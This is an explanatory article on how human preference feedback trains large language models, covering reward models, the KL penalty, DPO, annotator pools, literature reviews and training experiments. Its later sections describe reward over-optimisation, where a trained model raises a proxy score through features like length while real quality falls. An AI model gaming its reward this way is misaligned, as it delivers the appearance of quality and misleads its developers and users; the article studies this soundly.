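# Human feedback for large language models: how it is collected and used, and the limits of subjective preferences

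## How human feedback becomes a training signal

In the training of large language models, human feedback means people's judgements of what a model writes. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This makes it fluent, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train the model further, in stages called post-training, to make it useful as an assistant. Some of this training can use automatic checks, such as a program that verifies a sum or runs a piece of code. Developers rely on people to judge qualities that no program can verify, such as whether an explanation is clear, a refusal is tactful or a poem is good. They usually show a person two responses and record which one the person chooses.

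The best-known way to use such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Automatic checks and judgements by other models have since taken over some of the work. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that human choices remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, but they doubt whether those choices always measure what developers suppose.

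### One prompt, two responses

For example, a user might write, "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a stain that was there when I moved in. What can I do?" The developer gives this prompt twice to a model that has already learned from example answers written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model picks each word partly by chance, so the two responses differ. Response A only lists four steps. Response B opens with sympathy, explains the law in general terms and recommends a lawyer. An annotator reads both and clicks on A. The prompt, the two responses and the label marking A as chosen make up a preference pair.

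The method relies on people finding it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one themselves. But the label "chosen" is relative, as Lambert points out in the book's chapter on preference data. If responses A and B both misstate the law, the label still records only that A was better than B.

Annotators often give more detail than the training uses. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Developers commonly then reduce the answer to a plain A or B, so a slight preference for A and a strong one are recorded identically. Most interfaces also lack a way to reject both responses. In a review of the field, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) note that this may be a particular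 problem when annotators are judging harm, because they must prefer one answer even when both are dangerous.

### Turning choices into scores

Training needs far more judgements than people could supply, because the language model keeps producing new responses as it changes. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict how much people would prefer a response. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the set of its adjustable parameters.

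Annotators supply choices, though, and the reward model has to supply scores. Something must connect the two, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator who sees prompt $x$ chooses A over B. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if A's score is higher by 3, it is about 95%.

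The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score for the deposit question changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over a third response C 73% of the time, the formula also predicts that they will choose A over C about 88% of the time. If a majority chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores can fit those choices.

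To fit the reward model, the developer looks for parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose (the "winner"), $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss before averaging when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Pairs in which the rejected response scores far higher add the most to the loss and change the parameters the most. Because the reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, it can also score responses that no annotator has read.

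### Training the language model against the scores

The language model now practises. It writes a response to the deposit question, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more probable. No annotator takes part in this loop. What the developer is trying to maximise is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{X},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{X}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

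Here $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of training prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of $\pi$ from the start of this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as $\pi$ shifts towards text that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

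Developers accept that drawback because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. Its scores are most reliable for responses similar to those the annotators judged. For less similar responses, training can find text that scores well for bad reasons, such as length. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The penalty slows this down. Collecting new response pairs from the current model also helps, so developers often alternate between labelling and training. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection behind Meta's Llama 2.

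The choice of $\beta$ does more than guard against error, and a little algebra brings this out. The model that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and A's score leads by the amount that matches a 73% majority. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model favours A over B by 73 to 27, exactly as the annotators did. With $\beta = 0.5$ the split becomes 88 to 12. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 20,900 to one, and B has in effect disappeared. A setting chosen for technical reasons can thus turn a moderate majority among annotators into near-certainty in the product.

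Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model, and Lambert sets out the derivation. It starts from the solution just given and solves it for the score: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

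$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model. In practice, its results can differ from RLHF's because standard DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while RLHF scores new responses during training. Both methods rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so any flaws in that assumption affect both.

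### What 73 choices in 100 can mean

Suppose 100 annotators each compare A and B once, and 73 choose A. A reward model that fits this result exactly must satisfy $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.73$, so the gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. (Real datasets often have a single label for each pair, and the reward model then has to infer the gap from similar pairs.)

Two different populations could have produced those choices. In a wavering population, each annotator picks A 73% of the time and B otherwise, depending on mood, attention or what catches their eye. In a divided population, 73% of people always pick A and 27% always pick B. Both populations yield the same expected data, the same loss and the same gap of 1, so a single score doesn't show which one made the choices.

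*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why preference data do not distinguish random error from settled disagreement. The Bradley–Terry model came into use here to account for noise and inconsistency in people's judgements on a single underlying scale of value. The paper instead writes the value of a response as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is "hidden context", meaning anything that influenced the judgement but that the reward model never receives as input. Hidden context includes an annotator's identity, a momentary lapse, or the instruction to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness. The data contain only the average over $z$, which combines error and disagreement, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not separate them.

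Inter-annotator agreement, the usual check on label quality, also fails to distinguish a population of waverers from a divided one. In either population, two different annotators chosen at random give the same answer about 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). Asking the same person twice does distinguish them, because waverers match their earlier answer about 61% of the time, while members of the divided population always do. That test requires repeated items and a record of who gave each answer, but Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the more widely used RLHF datasets seldom have the same person judge the same output again.

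For users the difference is large. If everyone wavers, a model that always writes A disappoints nobody very much. If people are divided, more than a quarter of them always get the response they would have turned down. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the standard method merges such groups by a known voting rule, the Borda count, whose consequences are a matter for the mathematics of voting.)

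### What else people can tell a model

A choice between two responses is ordinal feedback, which shows which response a person prefers but not by how much. A rating is cardinal feedback, which gives each response a number. Kirk and colleagues catalogue several other forms. The main trade-off is between how much information a judgement conveys and how much work it takes.

| Form | What it conveys | What it costs |
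|---|---|---|
| Choice between responses | Which one is better, with no reason and often no strength | Reading two or more responses, then one click |
| Rating of one response | A level of quality, or a score on one attribute such as factual support | Little time per item, but annotators use the scale differently |
| Written comment | What is wrong and why | Writing time, and a method for turning prose into a training signal |
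| Edit | Where the fault lies and what would repair it | Close reading and rewriting |
| Demonstration | A complete example of a good response | The most skill and effort, since someone must write it |
| User's implicit reaction | Some trace of satisfaction, such as the mood or length of a reply | Almost nothing to collect, but the meaning is uncertain |

Developers can convert one form of feedback into another, for example by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one to make a preference pair. A thumbs-up in a chat product has features of both a rating and an implicit reaction, because users give it deliberately and to a single response, but only when they feel like it. Kirk and colleagues also describe datasets built from social media, where people became annotators without knowing it.

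Even preference labels, the cheapest form of deliberate feedback, are expensive at scale. Lambert estimates that one human label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgement instead of a person, costs less than one cent. A contract of about $500,000, which Lambert considers small, therefore buys at most 500,000 human labels and perhaps only 50,000. Such a contract might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Outsiders don't know the balance of human and AI judgements used in the latest models, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

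### Preferences, values and noise

A preference ranks particular things, as when an annotator would rather have answer A than answer B on a given day. A value is a standard that a person applies across many cases, such as honesty or respect for other people's choices. The annotator who picked the four-step answer about the deposit may like short answers or may believe that tenants deserve to know their rights, but the label is the same in either case. A person's preference can also conflict with their values, as when someone who values honesty picks the more flattering of two replies.

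Developers have not kept the ideas separate either. In the work that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, some developers wanted text that was "pro-social" or less "immoral", and some wanted text that was coherent or engaging. The popular goal of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant combines both kinds of aim, and developers treat annotators' choices as evidence of how well a response meets them.

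People sometimes confuse subjective judgements with noisy ones. A judgement is subjective when the right answer depends on who is judging, and noisy when it varies for reasons unrelated to the response. An annotator who always prefers the gentler tone is making a consistent but subjective judgement, while one who misreads a sum and marks the wrong answer as correct adds noise to a factual question. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", such as when choosing between two poems. Adding annotators cancels noise if the errors fall equally on both sides, but on a subjective question it only measures more exactly how many people prefer each response.

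Errors that lean one way do not cancel out. If annotators favour whichever response appears first, or react to a surface feature of the wording, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate that is still biased. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts can have a real, weak preference, and that training on it is defensible, provided the variation comes from the annotator giving different weight to considerations that matter. However, an annotator who has no view, or who is responding to the order of presentation, can produce the same 75%.

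### Three assumptions

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the whole procedure assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that pooling them recovers something meaningful. They consider these assumptions plausible for many tasks, particularly where one response is clearly better than the other. But each assumption can fail on its own when questions are contested, unfamiliar or value-laden.

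Annotators may have no preference to report, but the interface requires an answer, so someone with no opinion about how to advise a tenant will still give one. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Annotators may also form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind, and might have formed a different one on another day. Such a constructed preference is hard to dismiss as error, since the considerations behind it may be real, but it is a poor guide to what the same person would choose in a new setting.

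The task may also measure something other than the intended preference. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can be consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal that they are answering different questions. Display order can also distort the results. If response A always appeared first, and 73 of 100 indifferent people chose it because of its position, the reward model would again learn a gap of 1.

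Pooling annotators' judgments is safest when their disagreements are random errors around a shared answer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that work in this field often relies on unsatisfactory simplifying assumptions that preferences and values are stable, universal and objective. In the divided population, where 73 people are sure of A and 27 are sure of B, the fitted gap of 1 implies a mild, uncertain preference for A that none of the 100 annotators holds.

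## Literature reviews: how learning from feedback developed

Kirk and colleagues based their criticism of the field's assumptions on 95 papers that they read and coded individually. Their automated search ended in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so the review shows how researchers gathered feedback just as the method was moving from research projects into products. Later surveys and audits cover developments up to 2026, but they have had less information to draw on because developers now publish far less about their annotators.

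### Choosing and coding the papers

Kirk and colleagues searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics and a large preprint server for titles containing at least two keywords, such as "human", "feedback" or "harm". After removing duplicates, they had 175 papers. They kept the 57 that sought to adapt AI systems to human preferences or values, dealt mainly with language, and contained some empirical work. They then applied the same criteria to 72 works from the reference lists and added 38 of them.

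Deciding which papers were about human preferences required judgement. Two coders assessed the same 70 papers and agreed on 82% of them, well above the 56% or so expected if each had accepted a third of the papers at random. They initially gave opposite verdicts on two machine-translation papers that used similar methods.

Of the 95 papers, 14 mainly evaluated models and 9 predicted people's values from material such as social media posts. The review concentrates on the other 72, which trained models towards some idea of what people prefer. Of these, 22 used older kinds of model and 50 used large language models. For each paper, the coders used a form to record, among other things, whether it referred to preferences or values, how freely annotators could interpret words like "helpfulness", how many people gave feedback, and whether the paper described them.

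Kirk and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their review. They read only academic papers in English, although much of the debate about model behaviour takes place on blogs and forums. They left out the separate literatures on bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and DPO appeared after their cut-off. They also excluded research on games, which leaves the largest gap in their history because the method of learning a reward from comparisons developed there.

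### Translation, dialogue and substitutes for people

The 22 earlier papers, published between 2014 and 2019, were mostly about machine translation and dialogue. None aimed to align a model with human values. Some researchers wanted to personalise a system, for example to keep an author's personality in a translation or to tailor a shopping assistant to its customer. Most studied preferences they assumed nearly everyone shared, such as those about word order.

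Few of these researchers asked people for feedback directly, because collecting it was slow and expensive. Some treated the sentiment or length of a user's messages as a sign of satisfaction. Others wrote rules for a good reply's length, tone or use of the user's vocabulary, and scored the system on how well it followed them.

Researchers also often simulated feedback. A system would translate a sentence from a TED talk or a European Parliament speech, and a program would score the result by its similarity to an existing human translation, in place of a person's rating. In dialogue research, a simulated user marked each conversation as a success or a failure. Such feedback is cheap and consistent, but a similarity score can only reward closeness to an existing answer, so it doesn't help when a request has many good answers or when nobody has written one yet.

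In 2017 and 2018, Lawrence and colleagues compared forms of human feedback and found ratings more useful than pairwise comparisons, yet comparisons became the standard. Other researchers in this period acknowledged that human feedback was noisy but still tried to extract a single preference from it.

### The turn to direct comparisons

Lambert covers the missing part of the history. In an early system called TAMER, people scored the actions of a software agent, which learned a model of those scores and used it to choose its actions. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between short stretches of an agent's play in Atari games, and trained a reward model on the choices. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, with a reward model and a KL penalty much like today's. Over the next three years researchers used the approach to train models to summarise,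 follow instructions and answer questions with the help of a web browser. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for its earlier model InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

The new systems were general assistants that had to handle requests no one foresaw, so the old substitutes, such as scoring a translation against a reference, were less useful. In the 50 papers on large language models, researchers often turned to human feedback because they had no clear measure of success. Many sought "high-quality" or "human-preferred" text, but Kirk and colleagues found little discussion of whether people agree on what high quality is. At the same time, papers began to address values, with goals such as safer or less toxic text.

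Peer review became less common as the work grew more influential. Of the 22 earlier papers, 18 had passed peer review, but only 21 of the 50 later papers clearly had. Many of the unreviewed papers came from large companies, which often review work internally before posting it.

### Who the annotators were

Almost all of the 50 papers relied on crowdworkers, hired through platforms and vendors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. At least 13 also relied on their own authors, who wrote example prompts, drafted principles or evaluated the results. For one paper, two authors provided the feedback and two others carried out the human evaluation.

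Most papers used fewer than 100 people. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) gives more detail on some of the best-known projects by auditing the public documents behind six model families from five developers. The table combines its findings with the figures from Kirk and colleagues.

| Project | Volume of data | Who gave the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021) | About 17,000 published comparisons | Five people supplied half of the data |
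| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | About 51,000 prompts, with four to nine responses ranked for each | About 40 contractors, who passed a screening test |
| Helpful and harmless data (Anthropic, 2022) | About 160,000 published comparisons | US crowdworkers, 20 of whom supplied 80% of the data |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | About 1.4 million comparisons | Number and background not disclosed |

If the 80% figure holds for the comparisons that Anthropic published, those 20 people made an average of about 6,400 choices each. InstructGPT's format also gave individuals extra weight, because one person's ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in five countries made a median of 67 comparisons each.

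Chalkidis's figures suggest that Kirk and colleagues are too sweeping when they describe the workforce as overwhelmingly English-speaking Americans aged 25 to 34 with Master's degrees. Anthropic's crowdworkers were all in the United States, and 68% of them were white, but 53% of InstructGPT's annotators came from Southeast Asia and only 17% from the United States. Both groups were highly educated, and three-quarters of InstructGPT's annotators were under 35.

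Outsiders cannot check this for most projects, because only nine of the 50 papers documented their workforce well, for example with a demographic breakdown. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous annotator ID to every judgement, so that others can see who disagreed with whom. Some developers have moved in this direction. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite HelpSteer2, a public dataset whose makers first released only average scores and later added individual scores.

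### Five unresolved challenges

The review describes five challenges for the field. In the introduction, two are conceptual and three are practical, but in a later section three are conceptual. The challenge classified differently is probably the incompleteness of feedback, which looks practical because it would remain a difficulty even if everyone agreed on how a model should behave.

Kirk and colleagues argue first that preferences and values are not universal, and that popular formulas such as "helpful, honest and harmless" hide this. Almost anyone can endorse these words, which they call "empty signifiers", because they are abstract enough for people to read their own meanings into them. Ranking the values behind the words is not a purely technical problem, so Kirk and colleagues suggest drawing on human rights law and on legal systems, which have long been used to turn abstract principles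 into decisions. They consider it dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements with broad effects on society.

The argument has limits, since even a vague standard rules out a good deal. For example, two annotators with very different ethics may both reject instructions for building a bomb. But the argument applies well to contested cases, and practice had changed little by 2025. Chalkidis found that all six model families still pursued some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The development teams most likely set these objectives in every case, though this was undocumented for half of the families.

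Another problem is that papers define "preference" differently, as a judgement of usefulness, a taste in style, or a principle of behaviour. The difference matters because people may object more strongly to a model that offends their values than to one that writes in a style they dislike. With summaries, for instance, researchers seldom say which qualities every reader should want and which, like tone, are up to the individual.

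Feedback is also incomplete, because no one can collect judgements on everything a model might do. A model trained to respond safely to users who deny the Holocaust may also handle other wordings of the same request, but it won't necessarily respond safely to someone who denies that the earth is round or that vaccines work. Kirk and colleagues add that the order of feedback may affect the result, so a developer can't easily tell whether a different order would have produced a better model.

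Even an agreed value has to be turned into instructions that annotators can follow. Some developers write prescriptive guidelines that tell annotators exactly how to judge, but several still found low inter-annotator agreement. Others invite subjective judgements and so don't expect annotators to agree. Anthropic, for example, let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which approach they take. Instructions can also change within a single project. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

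The fifth challenge, that crowdworkers and social media users are neither representative nor sufficient, depends on the others. Values differ between people and guidelines leave room for interpretation, so the outcome depends on who the annotators are. Otherwise, 20 careful annotators might serve as well as 20,000. Kirk and colleagues propose recruiting more broadly and weighting people's voices on democratic or jury-like principles. They also warn that more detailed feedback can increase bias when it comes from a narrow group, which is a reason to broaden recruitment before asking annotators for more detail.

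### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The amount of data grew first, from between 50,000 and 200,000 preference pairs in early projects to millions in later ones. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes annotators who wrote their own prompts before choosing between responses. For Llama 3, Meta also had annotators edit the chosen response, so some prompts had three ranked responses. By then, however, most of the data used after the initial training phase came from other models.

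AI feedback accounts for part of that change. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that AI feedback shifts important decisions from the people who contribute data to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. This bears on the fifth challenge. Kirk and colleagues worried about 20 people's influence over a dataset, and a judging prompt might have a single author. However, if the developer publishes the prompt, others can inspect it in a way they can't inspect 20 people's habits.

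Rewards from automatic checks also replaced some human feedback, mostly in mathematics and coding. Lambert describes training on these rewards as the newest kind of post-training and the main area of innovation, and calls RLHF "just one piece" of post-training. The training recipes for the open model Tülu 3 and DeepSeek's R1 were milestones in this change.

Developers who use checks of this kind must still decide what else to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they may also care about style, consistency or length, and that many tasks have no answer that is simply correct. Developers have responded with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A judging model applies the criteria one at a time, and the results are combined into a single score. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent technical reports from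 companies including DeepSeek and Xiaomi suggest that rubrics and similar signals now matter in large-scale training.

Developers have also sought out specialists to judge responses in fields such as medicine, but specialists can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists the same rubric and 360 model responses to mental health prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rubric's factors, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They differed most over suicide and self-harm, and the researchers used interviews to trace their ratings to different clinical philosophies. Three people can't represent a profession, but the result shows that hiring experts may replace one kind of disagreement with another.

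Meanwhile, developers disclosed less and less. Chalkidis graded the information available for each model on ten questions, such as who set the objectives and how the developer chose its annotators. Only the GPT, Claude and Llama families had good early documentation, and it declined sharply or stopped in later releases. Chalkidis suggests that developers had turned their attention to reasoning and new capabilities, had little new to report about human feedback, or had replaced much of it with AI feedback. Commercial secrecy is another possibility. Human annotation continued, however. Since 2023, journalists have reported on outsourced annotation work, much of it in the Global South.

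### Where developers still use human preferences

Human preferences are still used mainly for tasks whose results no program can check. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of training signal for such tasks. Researchers have also used preference data to train models that write rubrics, and rubrics to generate artificial preference data. A person's choice between two responses can therefore influence a model that was never trained directly on that choice.

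*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, says that most large-scale pipelines still rely mainly on binary preference labels. This is compatible with Chalkidis's finding that most of the data is now synthetic, because a model can produce a label saying "A is better than B" as easily as a person can. The survey treats the form of feedback and its source separately.

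Less evidence explicitly mentions the people involved. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 states that data workers select preferred model outputs for training, and the company said something similar about Claude 4 in 2025. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that major companies employ full-time teams to label preference data. Yet Chalkidis found that the most recent documents, including those for GPT-5 and Claude 4, do not explain how human data enters training, if it does at all. It is fair to conclude that companies were still paying for human preferences in 2025, but how much those preferences influence the newest models is unknown.

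### Practice and effects

Reviews are good evidence of what researchers do and report. Other researchers could reread the 50 papers to check the finding that 41 lacked solid documentation of their workforce. But when a company publishes nothing about its annotators, a reviewer can't tell from its documents whether it trains them carefully, doesn't train them at all, or has stopped using them.

Counting how often practices occur also cannot establish their effects. Kirk and colleagues write that narrow workforces have introduced political and religious biases into models, but they cite another team's experiment for this claim, which their own coding of the literature could not have shown. The 20 people who produced most of Anthropic's data may have steered its model in an unusual direction, or a thousand others might have made much the same choices. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement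 Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) raises a similar question, whether labelling preferences all day changes professional annotators' own preferences. Answering it would require testing the same annotators before and after they do the work. To learn how feedback affects a model, researchers have to train one model with it and one without, then compare the two.

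## Training experiments: how far feedback improves a model

The choice of control model affects how much such a comparison reveals. Almost any assistant looks good beside a model trained only to predict text. A stricter control receives the same training except for the human judgements, but the best-known experiments only partly meet this standard.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In an early experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues studied a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They started with a model that had learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users write of their own posts, then trained it with RLHF on about 65,000 human comparisons. The control models had only learned to imitate these summaries.

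Annotators then compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 43% of the time for an imitation-only model ten times its size. On a seven-point scale, annotators gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model and 20% of those from an imitation-only model of the same size. The Reddit users' summaries got the top mark 23% of the time, so they were a weak baseline.

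Some of the gain came from length, because the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the preference for their models' summaries over the Reddit users' fell by about five percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the imitation-only model.

In an earlier project, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their annotators to apply the researchers' standard, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. About one pair of judgements in four conflicted, even though the task was short and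 the instructions were detailed.

Annotators spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the team could not afford an equal quantity of carefully written summaries for a control model to imitate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra paid work rather than from the use of comparisons. The experiment shows that comparisons work, but not whether they work better than good demonstrations at the same price.

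### General assistants

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. Contractors judged InstructGPT's responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Control model | What the control lacked | InstructGPT's win rate |
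|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Demonstrations and preference training | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | The same, though the examples help it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on demonstrations | Preference training | 73% |

The last comparison is the most informative about human preferences, because both models had learned from written demonstrations. Annotators also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result partly reflects how poorly a raw text predictor works as an assistant, although it is often taken as a measure of how much feedback helps.

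InstructGPT improved on some other measures but not all. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When a task required it to use only the text supplied, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It also still accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

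InstructGPT also became worse than GPT-3 at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning, and annotators liked the resulting model just as much.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported that feedback training improved results on almost all their standard language tests and did not conflict with training in specialised skills such as Python programming. They updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week with new human judgements. The two teams used different models, tests and training methods, so their results do not contradict each other. Together, the results suggest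 that feedback training need not weaken a model's other abilities.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how heavily a model can be trained against a reward model before the reward model stops being useful. They trained several summarisers with different KL penalties and had annotators compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse even though the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

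To chart this decline in detail, researchers would need a vast number of human judgements, since every point on the curve requires enough of them to estimate a win rate. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a model in the annotators' place:

1. They chose one reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth.
2. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, as annotators would.
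3. They fitted a second reward model, the "proxy", to those labels.
4. They optimised a language model's output against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.
5. They scored the output with both reward models as the optimisation went on.

At first, the responses that the proxy scores highly are mostly better ones, so the proxy score and the gold score both rise. As training continues, the easy improvements run out, and a growing share of the gain in the proxy score comes from responses that it scores too highly, until at some point the gold score starts to fall.

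For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the change in the gold score, and $d$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. $a$ determines the early gains, and $b$ determines how quickly they erode. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $R$ peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where $R = bd$. $R$ returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

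The peak is sensitive to $b$. For example, with made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 with a gain of 1.8, and at about 148 the model is no better than when it started. Lowering $b$ to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 and raises the gain to 3.1. A moderately better reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality starts to fall.

Both constants depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Size had the more regular effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law for data. A developer therefore cannot use the curve to predict how much further training another 10,000 labels would allow.

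DPO has the same problem, although it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality and found that the same formula fitted DPO and similar methods well. A simple parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

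The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for human judges because it is also a reward model. If it and the proxy both overrate long answers, longer answers look like real progress in the experiment, and the decline might begin sooner with human judges. The summary experiment used real people and found a curve of the same shape, though with far fewer points.

### What a reward model's accuracy predicts

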